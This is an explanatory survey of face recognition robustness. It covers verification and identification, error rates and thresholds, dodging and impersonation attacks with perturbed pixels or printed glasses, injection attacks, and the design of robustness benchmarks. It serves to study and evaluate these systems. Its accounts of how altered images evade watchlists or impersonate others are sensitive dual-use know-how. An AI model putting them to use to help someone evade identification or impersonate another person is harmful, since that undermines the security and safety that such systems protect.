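# Robustness of face recognition to adversarial and occlusion attacks in verification and identification

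## How face recognition works and how it is attacked

Face recognition automatically compares face images to establish who a person is. It is used to unlock phones, match travellers with their passports at borders, and search police photograph collections. Modern systems rely on deep neural networks, which turn a face image into a list of numbers. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) dates the shift to these networks to 2014, when DeepFace, a network trained on four million images, first rivalled human performance on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of everyday photographs.

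As with other image classifiers, small, carefully chosen changes to an image can change the output of these networks. An image altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example. A mask or a pair of sunglasses can also change the output, whether or not the wearer intends it. A system's robustness is the degree to which its decisions stay correct under such changes. It depends on the network and on the decision the system has to make.

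### From photograph to similarity score

*The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2020) divides the process into detection, alignment and representation. A detector finds each face and returns the coordinates of a bounding box with a confidence score. Alignment first locates a few landmarks, commonly five: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks fall in standard positions, and crops it to a fixed size. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of the FaceNet model from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors. Du and colleagues add that a weak stage limits the whole system, so if a scarf prevents the detector from finding a face, that face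 never reaches the representation stage.

In the representation stage, a network maps the aligned crop to an embedding, a vector that describes the face. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) gives typical sizes for a system built on ArcFace, a widely used model trained with a margin-based loss, which requires extra separation between identities. The system reduces a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values to an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 in total), and then to an embedding of 512 numbers. Comparing this embedding with a second one gives a single score.

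Developers train the network to tell apart the people in a large labelled collection, then remove the final classification layer so that the network outputs a vector of features instead of a name. Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that the people in that collection generally differ from those the system later enrols. An operator can therefore add a new person by storing one more vector, without retraining the network. For the same reason, an attacker usually has no class label to target, only the distance between two vectors.

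The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Most systems scale every embedding to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance then carries the same information:

$$\|a-b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,a\cdot b=2-2\cos(a,b)$$

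A system treats two embeddings as the same person if their similarity reaches a threshold, or equivalently if their distance is small enough. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a robustness benchmark covering 15 ordinarily trained models, lists a squared-distance threshold of 1.432 for a public ArcFace model. That converts to a cosine of 0.284, or an angle of about 73 degrees. An angle this wide can still indicate a match because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

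Thresholds do not carry over between products. The same benchmark uses 0.326 for a Microsoft service and 51.23 for a Tencent service, each on the vendor's own scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public evaluations of face recognition software, cautions in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that a similarity score is not a probability that two images match.

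### Verification and identification

Verification is a one-to-one check of a claimed identity. Unlocking a phone is an everyday example, and NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* describes the steps. During enrolment, the phone stores a template, which in a modern face system is one or more embeddings of the owner's face. At each unlock attempt, the phone makes another template from a new image, called the probe. It compares the two templates and unlocks if the similarity score is above the threshold.

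Identification is a one-to-many search of a gallery, the stored images or embeddings of enrolled people. In closed-set identification, the operator knows that the person in the probe is in the gallery. A company that has a photograph of every employee might search this way to identify someone in a picture from a staff meeting. The system sorts the gallery by similarity and always returns the best match, even when the resemblance is poor.

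A police watchlist calls for open-set identification, because most people who walk past the camera are not on the list. The system has to find the right gallery entry for a listed person and return nothing for everyone else, which means it must give every entry a low score when a stranger passes.

Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) showed in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* that verification and closed-set identification are special cases of the watchlist task. The task becomes verification when the gallery contains only one person, and closed-set identification when the threshold is low enough for every score to pass. An evaluator can therefore compute results for all three tasks from one matrix of similarity scores.

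Good results on one task don't guarantee good results on another. Günther and colleagues enrolled 602 people from LFW and tested the system on other photographs of them, on 1,070 people who were in the training data but not enrolled, and on 4,096 people who were in neither group. Cosine similarity worked well in the closed-set test but poorly when the system had to reject strangers. The embeddings came from a network that predates ArcFace, so the size of the gap is out of date, but open-set identification still has the added requirement of rejecting strangers.

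### Error rates and thresholds

NIST's current evaluations define two errors for verification and two for open-set identification. In closed-set identification, every probe shows someone in the gallery, so there is no false alarm rate, and evaluators usually report rank-1 accuracy instead.

| Task | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | False match rate (FMR) | Share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold |
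| Verification | False non-match rate (FNMR) | Share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold |
| Open-set identification | False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of searches for unenrolled people that return any candidate at or above the threshold |
| Open-set identification | False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right entry at or above the threshold |
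| Closed-set identification | Rank-1 accuracy | Share of searches in which the right person is the most similar entry |

Many papers call the two verification error rates the "false accept rate" and "false reject rate". In the international standard that NIST follows, those terms refer to errors over whole transactions, in which a user may get several attempts.

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) but raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). Suppose five same-person pairs score 0.72, 0.61, 0.48, 0.35 and 0.22, and five different-person pairs score 0.31, 0.18, 0.09, 0.02 and −0.05. At a threshold of 0.20, the system accepts all five same-person pairs and one different-person pair, so the FNMR is 0% and the FMR is 20%. At 0.40, it rejects all the different-person pairs but also two same-person pairs, so the FMR falls to 0% and the FNMR rises to 40%. No threshold eliminates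 both errors, because the two sets of scores overlap.

Operators usually choose the false positive rate that they can tolerate and set the threshold to meet it. For a phone, NIST suggests that one false match in 10,000 attempts might be reasonable. The same setting would be far too loose for a large gallery, where every search gives a stranger many chances to resemble someone. If a search consists of $N$ separate comparisons, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the relation as

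$$\mathrm{FPIR}=1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$$

which is close to $N\times\mathrm{FMR}$ while the product is small. With an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a gallery of 1,000 people produces a false alarm in about 9.5% of searches for strangers, and a gallery of 10,000 in about 63%. The formula describes most search algorithms. A significant minority do not work by independent comparisons, and some of these adjust their scores so that the false alarm rate stays level as the gallery grows.

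Some searches use no threshold. When detectives look for a suspect after a crime, the software can return a ranked list for human reviewers to judge. NIST considers rank-based accuracy appropriate for such searches, and accuracy at a strict threshold appropriate for automated uses such as aircraft boarding.

### Goals, knowledge and budget of an attacker

An attacker tries to cause one of these errors on purpose. In a dodging attack, the attacker alters an image so that the system does not recognize its subject, which could let a person on a watchlist walk by without triggering an alarm. In an impersonation attack, the attacker alters an image so that the system recognizes its subject as a chosen other person, such as the owner of a phone. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", and some papers call it "evasion". Others use "evasion" for any attack on a trained model, as opposed to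 one that corrupts its training data.

When Yang and colleagues attacked models with full access to them, the median change needed for impersonation was smaller than that needed for dodging in 14 of their 15 ordinarily trained models. Surveys commonly describe impersonation as harder because it has to move the embedding to one particular region, while dodging can move it in any direction, and Yang and colleagues also describe it as harder. A likely reason for their result is that they set the match threshold for the best accuracy on LFW, which puts it near the scores that pairs of strangers already get. A bank that required a very low false match rate would raise the threshold, making impersonation harder and dodging easier.

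Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's parameters to calculate how each pixel affects the embedding. A black-box attack does not use them. In a transfer attack, a common black-box method, the attacker computes the altered image on a substitute model and hopes the target will make the same mistake. Companies rarely publish the parameters of their products, so white-box results mostly serve as a worst case. Kilany and Mahfouz describe an intermediate case they call semi-white-box, in which the attacker has access to the target model while training an image generator and can then produce altered faces without that access.

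The perturbation budget caps how much the attacker may change. Write $\delta$ for the list of differences between the altered image and the original, one for each colour value of each pixel. Two norms are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest single change. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 out of 255 lets an attacker move a red value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128. A change of 8 is about 3% of the range, and the attacker can change every value in the image by that much at once. The l2 norm measures the total change, so an l2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values. In an image of only four values, changes of 8, −8, 8 and 0 have an l-infinity norm of 8 and an l2 norm of about 13.9. Changes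 of 0, 0, 0 and 13 have a smaller l2 norm, 13, but exceed an l-infinity budget of 8.

Papers report perturbation sizes in different units, so their figures can't always be compared directly. A budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale is 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale. Some papers also divide the l2 norm by the square root of the number of values, so that images of different sizes are comparable. If every value in a 112-by-112 colour crop changes by 8, the plain l2 norm is about 1,552 and the normalized one is 8.

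How much an attacker must change an image depends heavily on their access to the model. Yang and colleagues found that a standard iterative white-box attack needed a median l-infinity change of less than 2 levels out of 255 for all 15 ordinarily trained models, in both dodging and impersonation. They allowed changes of up to 8 levels in their black-box tests.

### Altered pixels and covered faces

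Norms suit changes that people are not supposed to notice. The attacker computes such a perturbation for a particular image and goal, and spreads it thinly over the face. It hides none of the face, so a human reviewer still sees the same person.

Ordinary occlusion, such as a surgical mask, a hand or a fringe of hair, hides part of the face but, unlike an adversarial attack, is not designed to influence the network. Kilany and Mahfouz group it with pose, lighting, expression and age as a reason two pictures of the same person differ. The natural way to measure its effect is to compare accuracy on covered and uncovered faces. Shop-bought sunglasses count as ordinary occlusion in testing even when a fugitive wears them to avoid recognition, because they carry no pattern computed against the model.

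In an adversarial occlusion attack, the attacker optimizes the colours or shape of an object, such as a pair of spectacle frames, until the face behind it dodges recognition or passes for someone else. The change is visible: a dark frame across pale skin can alter pixel values by 150 levels or more. A limit of 8 levels per pixel would rule it out, so experimenters limit the object's area and position instead. Good scores against faint perturbations are therefore weak evidence that a system resists printed glasses, and tests with surgical masks are weak evidence about either attack.

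### Where an attacker can alter the image

Whether faint pixel changes matter in practice depends on who controls the path from the camera to the software. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a talk by the editor of the European standard on the subject, distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a genuine camera something such as a mask, a printed photograph or a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds images into the system behind the camera or in place of it.

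At an airport gate or under a police camera, the operator owns the equipment and the connection, so an attacker can change only the face in front of the lens unless someone breaks into the system. The same is normally true of a stranger trying to unlock a stolen phone. Glasses, make-up and masks are the realistic threats in these settings, while a change of two levels out of 255 in pixel values would have to survive printing, lighting and camera noise.

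Remote identity proofing is much more exposed. A customer who opens a bank account online films their own face with their own device, so the bank cannot assume the video came from a real camera. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists injected video among the threats to enrolment and recommends authenticating the sensor, protecting the channel between device and server, and analysing incoming files for signs of forgery. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), the European specification for formal testing appeared in November 2024, and an international standard is due in 2027.

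Services that accept photographs from their users also let an attacker target the gallery. NIST (2025) describes morphing, in which a blend of two faces could let two people share one passport, and notes that trusted photo capture significantly reduces the threat.

Even an attacker who can inject or upload images has less control than most experiments assume. Yang and colleagues detect, align and crop each face before they compute the attack, so the altered pixels go straight to the recognition model. An uploaded photograph must first pass through the system's own detection, alignment and resizing, any of which can disturb a faint pattern. Success rates measured on prepared crops are best read as results for an attacker with direct access to the model's input, which a photo upload or a false camera does not provide.

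## What an attacker must achieve in verification and in identification

An attack with an altered image succeeds only if it changes the system's decision, and each task makes that decision differently. Verification compares one score with a threshold, closed-set identification ranks the image's scores against a gallery, and open-set identification does both. The same altered image can therefore change the decision in one task but not in another, even though the model computes the same embedding for it in both.

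### Success conditions for the three tasks

Let $s_a$ be the altered image's similarity to the stored photograph of the attacker, who is the person actually shown, and let $s_t$ be its similarity to the person being impersonated. Let $s_j$ be its similarity to gallery entry $j$, and let $\theta$ be the similarity threshold.

| Task | Dodging succeeds if | Impersonation succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
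| Verification | $s_a<\theta$ | $s_t\ge\theta$ |
| Closed-set identification | $\max_{j\ne a}s_j>s_a$ | $s_t>\max_{j\ne t}s_j$ |
| Open-set identification | $s_a<\theta$ or $\max_{j\ne a}s_j>s_a$ | $s_t\ge\theta$ and $s_t>\max_{j\ne t}s_j$ |

The open-set row describes a system that returns only its best match, and only when that match reaches the threshold. An impersonator must make the target's entry rank first and reach the threshold, whereas a dodger only has to make their own entry fail one of these tests. Some systems instead return every entry at or above the threshold, so a dodger must bring $s_a$ below $\theta$ even if someone else ranks higher.

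Even then, a fugitive whom the system mistakes for another person on a watchlist still sets off an alarm. Walking past unnoticed takes a stronger condition:

$$\max_j s_j<\theta$$

An intruder at a staff entrance wants the reverse, $\max_j s_j\ge\theta$, because any employee's identity will open the door. Salomon, Britto and colleagues (2021) built such a system in *Open-set Face Recognition for Small Galleries Using Siamese Networks*. It reports only whether a person is enrolled, not who they are. When they raised the number of enrolled people from about 8 to about 75 of the 83 in one dataset, the chance that an enrolled person's photograph scored better than a stranger's fell from 98% to 86%. They retrained the network for each gallery, so the drop reflects a harder training task as well as the extra chances for a stranger to resemble someone enrolled.

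Many attack papers use a narrower definition. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, treat identification as classification into $K$ labels, one for each enrolled person. A dodging attack succeeds if the model outputs any label other than the correct one, and an impersonation attack succeeds if it outputs the target's label. Because the model always outputs one of the $K$ labels, these criteria fit closed-set identification and do not cover searches that return no match.

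### An example with a threshold of 0.30

Suppose the gallery contains both the attacker and the target, and the threshold is 0.30. Three altered images give the following scores. Everyone not listed scores lower.

| Image | Attacker's own score | Other score | Verification | Closed-set search | Open-set search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.20 (nearest other person) | Rejected as the attacker | Returns the attacker | Returns nothing |
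| B | 0.40 | 0.35 (target) | Accepted as the target | Returns the attacker | Returns the attacker |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 (target) | Accepted as the target | Returns the target | Returns the target |

Image A dodges verification and the open-set search but not the closed-set search, because 0.25, though a poor score, is still the best. The attack would count as a failure in a closed-set test, even though a watchlist camera would have missed the attacker.

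With image B, the attacker could unlock the target's phone but could not pass for the target in a search, because the attacker's own photograph in the gallery scores higher than the target's. Without the attacker in the gallery, the target would rank first with a score of 0.35, and the open-set search would return the target. Anyone reporting an impersonation test on a gallery therefore has to state whether it includes the attackers.

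Image C makes the target rank first in both searches. It still matches the attacker in verification, and a search that listed every entry above the threshold would rank the attacker second.

*Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) describes evasion as harder than impersonation because the attacker's own face is in the gallery. In its experiments, impersonation worked for some victims, mainly those who resembled the attacker, but the systems correctly identified the attacker in every evasion attempt.

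### Why impersonation does not guarantee dodging

An image that matches the target can go on matching the attacker because the two acceptance regions overlap. Take two strangers whose embeddings are at right angles, as those of unrelated people roughly are. Suppose an attack turns the image's embedding through an angle $\varphi$, away from the attacker's stored embedding and straight towards the target's. The two scores are then

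$$s_a=\cos\varphi\qquad\qquad s_t=\sin\varphi$$

With a threshold of 0.30, the image matches the target once $\varphi$ reaches 17.5 degrees and stops matching the attacker only beyond 72.5 degrees, so verification would accept it as either person between those angles. The target ranks above the attacker once $\varphi$ exceeds 45 degrees. In a real attack, the embedding also moves in directions unrelated to both people, which lowers both scores.

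If two embeddings are at right angles, no image can score above 0.707 against both, because the squares of the two scores add up to at most 1. Impersonation therefore guarantees dodging only when the threshold is above 0.707, which is far higher than the public ArcFace threshold of 0.284.

Zhou and Ling (2024), in *PPR*, measured how often attacks end up in the overlap. They took pairs of different people from LFW and computed impersonation attacks on a small network, MobileFace, changing each colour value by at most 10 levels out of 255. They tested the resulting images on MobileFace itself and, as a transfer attack, on two other networks, FaceNet and IR152. Each network's threshold gave a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 on LFW. The table shows their results for DI, an attack that randomly transforms the image at each step to help the attack transfer. The last column can be calculated from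 the others.

| Network attacked | Accepted as the target | Rejected as the attacker | Successful impersonations that still matched the attacker | Both goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace (white-box) | 100% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| FaceNet (transfer) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 75.7% | 8.0% |
| IR152 (transfer) | 18.4% | 2.2% | 95.6% | 0.8% |

Across all seven attacks tested, between 76% and 99% of the transferred images that successfully impersonated the target still matched the attacker. Dodging does not imply impersonation either, since about 10% of the attempts on FaceNet produced images that matched neither the attacker nor the target.

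Zhou and Ling attribute the gap between white-box and transfer results to the position of the decision boundaries. On the network used to compute the attack, the image moves far enough to leave the attacker's region. Another network has different boundaries, and the same image usually ends up between them, where it matches two people. Some unaltered LFW photographs also match two people, but those people look alike.

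Optimizing the attack for impersonation and dodging together raised the dodging rate on FaceNet only from 18.2% to 26.5%, because the two goals require conflicting changes to the image. Zhou and Ling therefore removed the smallest 20% of the changes, which contribute least, and used the freed positions for new changes aimed mainly at dodging. The dodging rate rose to 35.5% on FaceNet and 6.8% on IR152, while the average transfer impersonation rate stayed at about 26%. Even with this method, most transfer attempts in their experiments failed to hide the attacker.

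Their dodging rates are probably also low because they compare each altered image with the photograph it was made from, so the attacker's own score starts at 1. A real gallery normally holds a different photograph of the attacker, so the score would start lower and the attack would not have to reduce it as much.

An attacker may also want to avoid resembling a third person, such as someone on a watchlist. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) allows for this with a list of identities to match and another of identities to avoid. One simple test altered a picture of Albert Einstein to match a randomly chosen person, and another altered a randomly chosen picture so that it no longer matched the person in it. Each succeeded in ten out of ten trials. Each trial had only one of these goals, so the results don't show how hard it is to achieve both at once.

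### How the size of the gallery changes the threshold

If the comparisons are independent, searching a gallery of $N$ people for someone who isn't in it produces no match with probability $(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$, where FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison. The false positive identification rate is therefore $1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$. With an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the rate is about 1% for a gallery of 1,000 people and 63% for a gallery of 100,000.

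Independence is a strong assumption, because every comparison in a search uses the same probe. Grother's NIST slides, *Face Recognition* (2026), show that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against the wrong person. Suppose that one probe in ten is of poor quality and that these probes cause all the false matches, while the overall FMR stays at 1 in 100,000. In a gallery of 100,000, nearly every search with a poor probe then raises a false alarm, and no other search does. The overall false alarm rate is 10%, rather than the 63% expected under independence, but each poor probe matches about ten people.

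False match rates also vary between groups of people. For one algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother reports rates among men aged 20 to 35 from the same country that range from about 1 in 24,000 for Poland to about 1 in 1,550 for Ghana. In a gallery of 1,000 such men, the formula gives a false alarm in about 4% of searches in the Polish case and 48% in the Ghanaian case. The algorithm's nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000 would have predicted 3%. NIST extends the formula to handle this. If the gallery contains $n_j$ people from group $j$, a stranger from group $i$ has a false positive identification rate of

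$$\mathrm{FPIR}_i=1-\prod_j(1-\mathrm{FMR}_{ij})^{n_j}$$

where $\mathrm{FMR}_{ij}$ is the false match rate between members of the two groups.

To keep false alarms at an acceptable level, an operator has to raise the threshold so that the FMR falls roughly in proportion to the size of the gallery. Under the simple formula, a false alarm rate of 1% requires an FMR of about 1 in 10 million for a gallery of 100,000 people, and about 1 in 1.2 billion for the gallery of 12 million police photographs that NIST uses in its tests.

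A higher threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. In the right-angle example, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.80 increases the turn needed to match the target from 17.5 to 53 degrees and reduces the turn needed to stop matching the attacker from 72.5 to 37 degrees. An attack success rate measured at a verification threshold therefore overstates the risk of impersonation, and understates the risk of dodging, in a large search that uses a higher threshold.

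The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) shows the same trade-off without an attacker. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, searched a gallery of about 180,000 images. Photographs of enrolled people scored between 3,981 and 18,922 against the right entry, while the best score for an unenrolled person never exceeded 3,051. Any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981 therefore gave no errors. At a threshold of 8,640, the system missed 10% of the enrolled people.

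Gallery size affects ranks as well as thresholds. Suppose an attack lowers the attacker's similarity score with their own gallery entry to a level that 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers exceed, and that the altered face matches other people's entries as an ordinary stranger's would. In a gallery of 1,000, the chance that somebody outranks the attacker's entry is about 10%. In a gallery of 100,000, about ten people outrank it on average, so it is almost certain that at least one does. A larger gallery therefore makes closed-set dodging easier and impersonation harder, because more people can outrank the attacker's entry or the target's.

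### One threshold for everyone

Some enrolled people have more lookalikes than others, so a single threshold does not suit everyone. If strangers rarely score above 0.15 against one person and often reach 0.35 against another, a threshold of 0.30 is needlessly strict for the first and too loose for the second. In a one-to-many search, false alarms come from the entries against which strangers score highest.

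Günther and colleagues inferred from their verification test that scores follow different distributions for different people, because raw cosine similarity did worse there than methods that adjust for such differences. They also argue that a fixed threshold suits open-set search badly, since what counts as unknown can change as more people are enrolled. In their open-set test, they counted an enrolled person as identified only if the right entry both ranked first and reached the threshold. As an alternative to raw cosine similarity, they tried the extreme value machine, a method that adjusts the scores for each gallery photograph. It takes the training images of other people that lie closest to that photograph, fits a statistical distribution to their distances, and estimates the probability that a new probe belongs to the enrolled person:

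$$\Psi=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{d}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $d$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and the scale $\lambda$ and shape $\kappa$ are specific to each gallery photograph. Requiring a probability of at least $p$ is the same as requiring

$$\cos\ge 1-\lambda(-\ln p)^{1/\kappa}$$

so the method in effect gives each photograph its own threshold. Someone with few lookalikes tends to get a larger $\lambda$ and a lower threshold. An impersonator who can choose a target might exploit that difference, just as other attacks exploit faces that match many enrolled people.

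The adjusted scores did better than raw cosine similarity at almost every false alarm rate, but the problem remained difficult. In the closed-set test, the best methods ranked the right person first in up to 96% of searches. When Günther and colleagues allowed false alarms for 1% of strangers, the extreme value machine identified only about 60% of the enrolled people. At an airport camera that captures 100 people a minute, such a system would raise about one false alarm a minute and miss about 40% of the enrolled people.

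Current software makes far fewer errors, as the error-free result at the National Physical Laboratory shows. But the photographs in that test were mostly of good quality, and none was adversarial. An attack can push scores back into the range where the scores of enrolled people and strangers overlap, and the choice between one threshold and many matters again in that range.

### When a person reviews the candidates

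When a person reviews the top $R$ entries of a search without a threshold, the attacker stays off the list only if at least $R$ other entries score higher than $s_a$. The National Physical Laboratory assumes that officers review up to 200 candidates from a search after a crime, and that a search returns up to six when an officer photographs someone in the street. If exactly ten other entries score higher than $s_a$, the attacker is left off a list of six but appears on a list of 200.

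Impersonation has to fool the reviewer as well as the software. With image C in the example, the reviewer would see the target's photograph first and the attacker's second. If the attack changed the pixels only faintly, the probe still looks like the attacker, and a careful reviewer is likely to pick the second candidate. Even if the attacker is not in the gallery, the reviewer can see that the probe and the target are different people. Dodging avoids this problem when it keeps the attacker off the list, because the reviewer never sees the attacker's photograph to compare with the probe.

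Human review is not a dependable safeguard, though. Grother notes that people compare unfamiliar faces less accurately than current algorithms do, especially when they are tired, untrained or short of time. His slides include the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face searches. A search without a threshold always returns candidates, even for someone who is not in the gallery, so its false alarm rate before review is 100%. The whole system's false alarm rate then depends on how often the reviewer accepts a wrong candidate.

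A reviewer can also undo a successful dodge by lowering the threshold. Grother illustrates this with a search in software from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police forces. The search returns nothing at a threshold of 45, but at 42 it returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. The dodge with image A would also fail at a threshold of 0.22, where the search would return only the attacker.

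## How robustness benchmarks for face recognition are built

A robustness benchmark specifies the photographs, comparisons, threshold and alterations so that researchers can test different models in the same way. Each choice affects the scores, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless these choices are reported with it.

Five benchmarks show the main ways to build a robustness test. RobFR (Yang and colleagues) computes new attacks for the models it tests. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) varies what the attacker knows and whether the attack uses faint pixel changes or objects such as glasses. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2020) introduced TALFW, a copy of LFW that contains ready-made adversarial images. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday disturbances such as snow, blur and ageing. *Adversarial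 Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that tested entries on a private set of attacks.

| Benchmark | Faces compared | Alterations | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobFR | Pairs from LFW, YTF, CFP-FP and MegaFace | Faint pixel changes | 15 ordinary models, 9 defended models, 2 commercial services |
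| FACESEC | 100 people from LFW, with two photographs each; also a classifier of 100 people | Faint pixel changes, glasses, stickers, face masks | 5 networks |
| TALFW | The 6,000 standard LFW pairs | 4,069 stored adversarial images | Open models and 4 commercial services |
| OODFace | Pairs from LFW, CFP-FP and YTF | 20 corruptions and 10 appearance changes, each at 5 severities | 19 models, 3 commercial services |
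| IJCB 2025 challenge | 11,000 same-person and 100,000 different-person pairs | 4 undisclosed attacks | Competition entries |

### Source images

Most benchmark builders start from a public collection, usually LFW, which has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Without an attack, the 15 ordinary models in RobFR classify between 98.2% and 99.7% of LFW's pairs correctly. Scores this high make LFW a poor test of accuracy, but they also make it convenient for testing robustness, because almost every error under attack is due to the attack.

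RobFR also includes harder datasets, with 5,000 pairs of YouTube clips from YTF and 7,000 pairs from CFP-FP that test recognition across frontal and profile views. Yang and colleagues drew another 6,000 pairs at random from MegaFace, a collection of a million images. They reached similar conclusions about the models on all four sources, which suggests that the choice of photographs matters less for comparing models than for measuring ordinary accuracy. The IJCB organizers used good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications. Such images are better suited to testing online identity checks than surveillance cameras.

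A benchmark can test conditions such as snow or a faulty sensor with real or simulated images. Kang and colleagues used simulation because real examples of rare conditions are expensive to collect. Simulation also lets an evaluator show the same face at five severities and see where recognition fails. The drawback is that simulated images may be less realistic. Kang and colleagues consider theirs close to real-world effects, but they used generative models to change age and expression, and these models may also change features that identify the person. Some of the measured errors could then come from the editing.

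In RobFR and OODFace, the software detects and aligns each face before altering it, so the tests of open models leave out detection failures, which can be common. When Kang and colleagues added light random noise to photographs, Tencent's commercial service failed to find a face in 48.9% of them. For TALFW, Zhong and Deng computed each perturbation on an aligned crop and then mapped it back into the original 250-by-250-pixel photograph, so a system under test can run its own detection and alignment.

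### Pairs or a gallery

The simplest benchmarks use pairs of photographs. The standard LFW test has 3,000 same-person pairs, which Yang and colleagues use for dodging attacks, and 3,000 different-person pairs, which they use for impersonation. They alter one photograph in each pair and keep the other as the reference. They chose verification because it has a standard protocol, and they argue that the results are also a good reference for identification. This is only partly true, because a search can still rank the right person first for an image that dodges verification.

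For FACESEC, Tong and colleagues took frontal photographs of 100 people from LFW and a second photograph of each person. Their "open-set" system compares a test photograph with one gallery photograph, without searching the whole gallery, and decides whether they match. They call it "open-set" because the people in the test were not in the training data. Their "closed-set" system is a classifier trained on 100 people, with 150 photographs of each for training, 30 for validation and one for the test. Neither system performs open-set identification, meaning a search that can return no match.

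### Threshold

For each model, Yang and colleagues use the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on LFW. The thresholds must differ because the models' scores are on different scales. Among the 15 ordinary models, the best squared-distance threshold ranges from 1.083 to 1.683, which corresponds to cosine similarities from 0.46 down to 0.16.

However, few operators would choose the threshold that maximizes accuracy. The public ArcFace model is 99.5% accurate, so it makes about 30 errors on 6,000 pairs. If half of them are false matches, its false match rate is 15 in 3,000, or 1 in 200. That is 50 times the rate of 1 in 10,000 that NIST suggests for a phone, so the test makes impersonation look easier, and dodging look harder, than they would be on a phone.

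The alternative is to fix the false match rate, which puts all models at the same level of security. Tong and colleagues set it to 0.1%, as do Zhong and Deng in their experiments on transfer attacks. This needs many different-person pairs. Zhong and Deng set their thresholds on the standard LFW pairs, of which only 3,000 show different people, so the threshold depends on very few of them:

$$3{,}000\times0.001=3$$

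With only three false matches, the 95% confidence interval for the false match rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. A few lookalikes or one wrong label could noticeably change the threshold and therefore the attack success rate. There are too few comparisons to measure a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, since the expected number of false matches would be 0.3.

The IJCB challenge has 100,000 different-person pairs. At a false match rate of 0.1%, these would give 100 false matches and a confidence interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. Pairing one photograph of each of LFW's 5,749 people would give about 16.5 million different-person pairs, compared with 3,000 in its standard list. The 16.5 million pairs are not independent, because each photograph appears in thousands of them, but they would still give a much better estimate of the threshold.

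### Attacks

OODFace measures how well a model handles disturbances not designed to deceive it. Its 20 corruptions cover lighting and weather, sensor faults, movement, data processing and occlusion. Its 10 appearance changes cover age, expression, head pose, and accessories and make-up. Each has five severity levels, which makes 150 versions of every test. Good results show that a model handles ordinary disturbances, but not that it resists attacks, because an attacker looks for the worst case, which random noise is very unlikely to produce.

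A benchmark for deliberate attacks can compute new images for each model or test every model on the same stored set. RobFR computes new images, so the attack can exploit each model's particular weaknesses. TALFW uses a stored set, with 6,000 pairs involving 7,701 photographs. Zhong and Deng used a greedy algorithm to select a small number of photographs that appear in as many pairs as possible. They then altered the 4,069 selected photographs, using private models to compute the changes.

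Stored images need only one comparison per pair, so they can be used to test commercial services whose parameters are secret. Four such services, from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++, scored between 97% and 99.5% on LFW and between 69% and 74% on TALFW. However, stored images cannot be adapted to the model being tested. A newer model may do well on TALFW because it differs from the private models of 2020, and an attacker with a more suitable substitute model could still defeat it.

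Benchmark builders also have to decide whether to include faint image changes, visible objects, or both. FACESEC includes both. Its stickers cover the cheeks and forehead, about 20% of the image, and its face masks carry a coarse 16-by-8 grid of colours because fine patterns do not print well on cloth. Yang and colleagues left such objects out. They argue that a patch's effect depends on its position, shape and size on each face, which makes it difficult to compare results fairly over thousands of varied photographs. Their benchmark suits attacks on uploaded or injected images, while FACESEC also represents an attacker in front of a camera.

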